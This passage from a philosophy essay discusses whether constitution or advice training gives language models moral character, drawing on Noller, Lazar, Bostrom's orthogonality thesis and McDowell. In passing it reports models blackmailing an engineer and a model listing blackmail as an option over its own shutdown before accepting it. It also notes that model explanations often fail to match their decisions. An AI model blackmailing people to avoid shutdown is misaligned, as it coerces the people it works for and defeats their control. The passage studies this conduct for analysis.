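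Even perfect transfer would not show that a model had learned good reasons. Suppose the uncles wrote a constitution of honour that fully explained why each kind of insult calls for revenge. A model trained on it would probably take revenge in more new cases than one trained on examples alone, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. As in the debunking argument, a method can work equally well for true and false convictions. Most people agree that blackmailing an engineer is wrong, so we can count fewer cases of blackmail as an improvement. If people disagree, as they do about which unjust rules a user may evade, we would first have to decide which answers were right.

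### Stable conduct and virtue

Jörg Noller argued in 2026 that models trained on a constitution show stable patterns of behaviour guided by norms, but that these patterns are not virtue or moral character in Aristotle's sense, because virtue requires embodied agency, feeling and practical judgment. He uses the term "Artificial Moral Character" for the way people build their own moral commitments into technical systems. He sees alignment, or making these systems act in keeping with human values, as a continuing responsibility of the people who build and govern them rather than a property of the systems.

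*Does Anthropic's Constitution Really Capture Virtue Ethics?* argues that training on a constitution still relies largely on rules, even though Anthropic describes its aim in terms of good character and wisdom. In *Virtue in the Machine*, Gounaris, Kosteletos and Kolliniati (2025) are willing to ascribe intellectual virtues to AI systems, and also functional virtues, in the sense that the virtue of an eye is to see clearly. They think it is debatable whether AI systems can have moral virtue, because moral virtue involves freedom of choice and people fix a machine's purposes in advance. But the girl did not choose the upbringing that gave her fairness as an end either, so the fact that someone else supplied a machine's purposes can't be enough reason to doubt that it could have moral virtue.

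Lazar's account of moral character suggests a good reply to Noller, although Lazar does not discuss him. Lazar thinks an agent has moral character if it understands enough to know right from wrong, is disposed to act on that knowledge, and has a coherent enough outlook to keep doing both in unfamiliar situations. These conditions do not include having a body or feelings. The judge who gives fair verdicts without enjoying them also seems to know what justice requires. Perhaps human beings need trained feelings because they start with appetites that would otherwise interfere with responding to reasons, and a system without such appetites could respond to reasons without trained feelings.

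Noller can answer that he was talking about virtue in Aristotle's sense. He is right about that, because Aristotle judges a person's character by what she enjoys and what pains her. But then Noller's argument leaves open whether a model could respond to ethical reasons without being virtuous.

It is doubtful that present models have character even by Lazar's standard. He and his colleagues wrote series of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the last. A series might describe saving one life, then ten, then a hundred. The models ranked the statements within a series correctly about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to choose between each statement and an unrelated one. A coherent agent should choose the statement from the series more often as the outcome it describes gets better. The best models scored only between 70 and 80 per cent on this test,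 though a model without the later training scored 10 per cent.

The models seemed less coherent on subjects further from their ethical training. Lazar suspects that the character they acquire from this training does not extend very far, but he has not yet tested this. He is confident that models can already recognise and understand reasons in individual cases described in writing. He says much less about whether they act on those reasons, and a model might know what it ought to do and still fail to do it.

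### Intelligence without upbringing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If he is right, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out for itself how to behave without this kind of training. The thesis is about which systems are possible, so it doesn't tell us what goals developers are likely to produce.

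Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if the Humean theory of motivation is false and a belief can move an agent without the help of a desire. A system that came to believe that blackmail is wrong might then stop blackmailing people for that reason alone. But it might also have a desire strong enough to override the belief, or become very intelligent without ever acquiring the belief. Or it might work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we could recognise as beliefs and desires.

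He also considers the possibility that some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them. Even then, he says, a system might be an excellent planner but lack some faculty it needed to understand those facts.

McDowell's view seems compatible with Bostrom's thesis, though this is an inference, since McDowell was not writing about AI. He thinks that seeing an ethical requirement can be enough to move a person, but that seeing one takes upbringing as well as intelligence. His first rational wolf had only the intelligence. On this view, a very intelligent system with the wrong training, or none, could plan very well and still fail to see ethical reasons. McDowell would add that the system was missing something, a claim that Bostrom's thesis does not require.

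It is harder to say whether training a language model could count as an upbringing in McDowell's sense. A child usually learns one family's way of seeing things, whereas a language model first learns from the writings of many people, including some who forgive insults and some who avenge them. Lazar describes a model at this stage as a mixture of a vast number of possible characters, one of which later training makes prominent. If this is right, later training mainly directs a capacity the model already has rather than creating one. That would help explain how only three million tokens of advice could make such a difference, though Kutasov and his colleagues do not offer this explanation.

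Models can at least appear to step back from an inclination, as McDowell's wolf does. In a sample answer from the model trained on advice, the AI lists five things it could do about its shutdown, including blackmail, and concludes that it should accept the company's decision. A person who wrote this would probably be deliberating. To say the same of the model, we would also need to know whether it would have acted differently if its list had led to a different conclusion, because models' explanations often fail to match their decisions.
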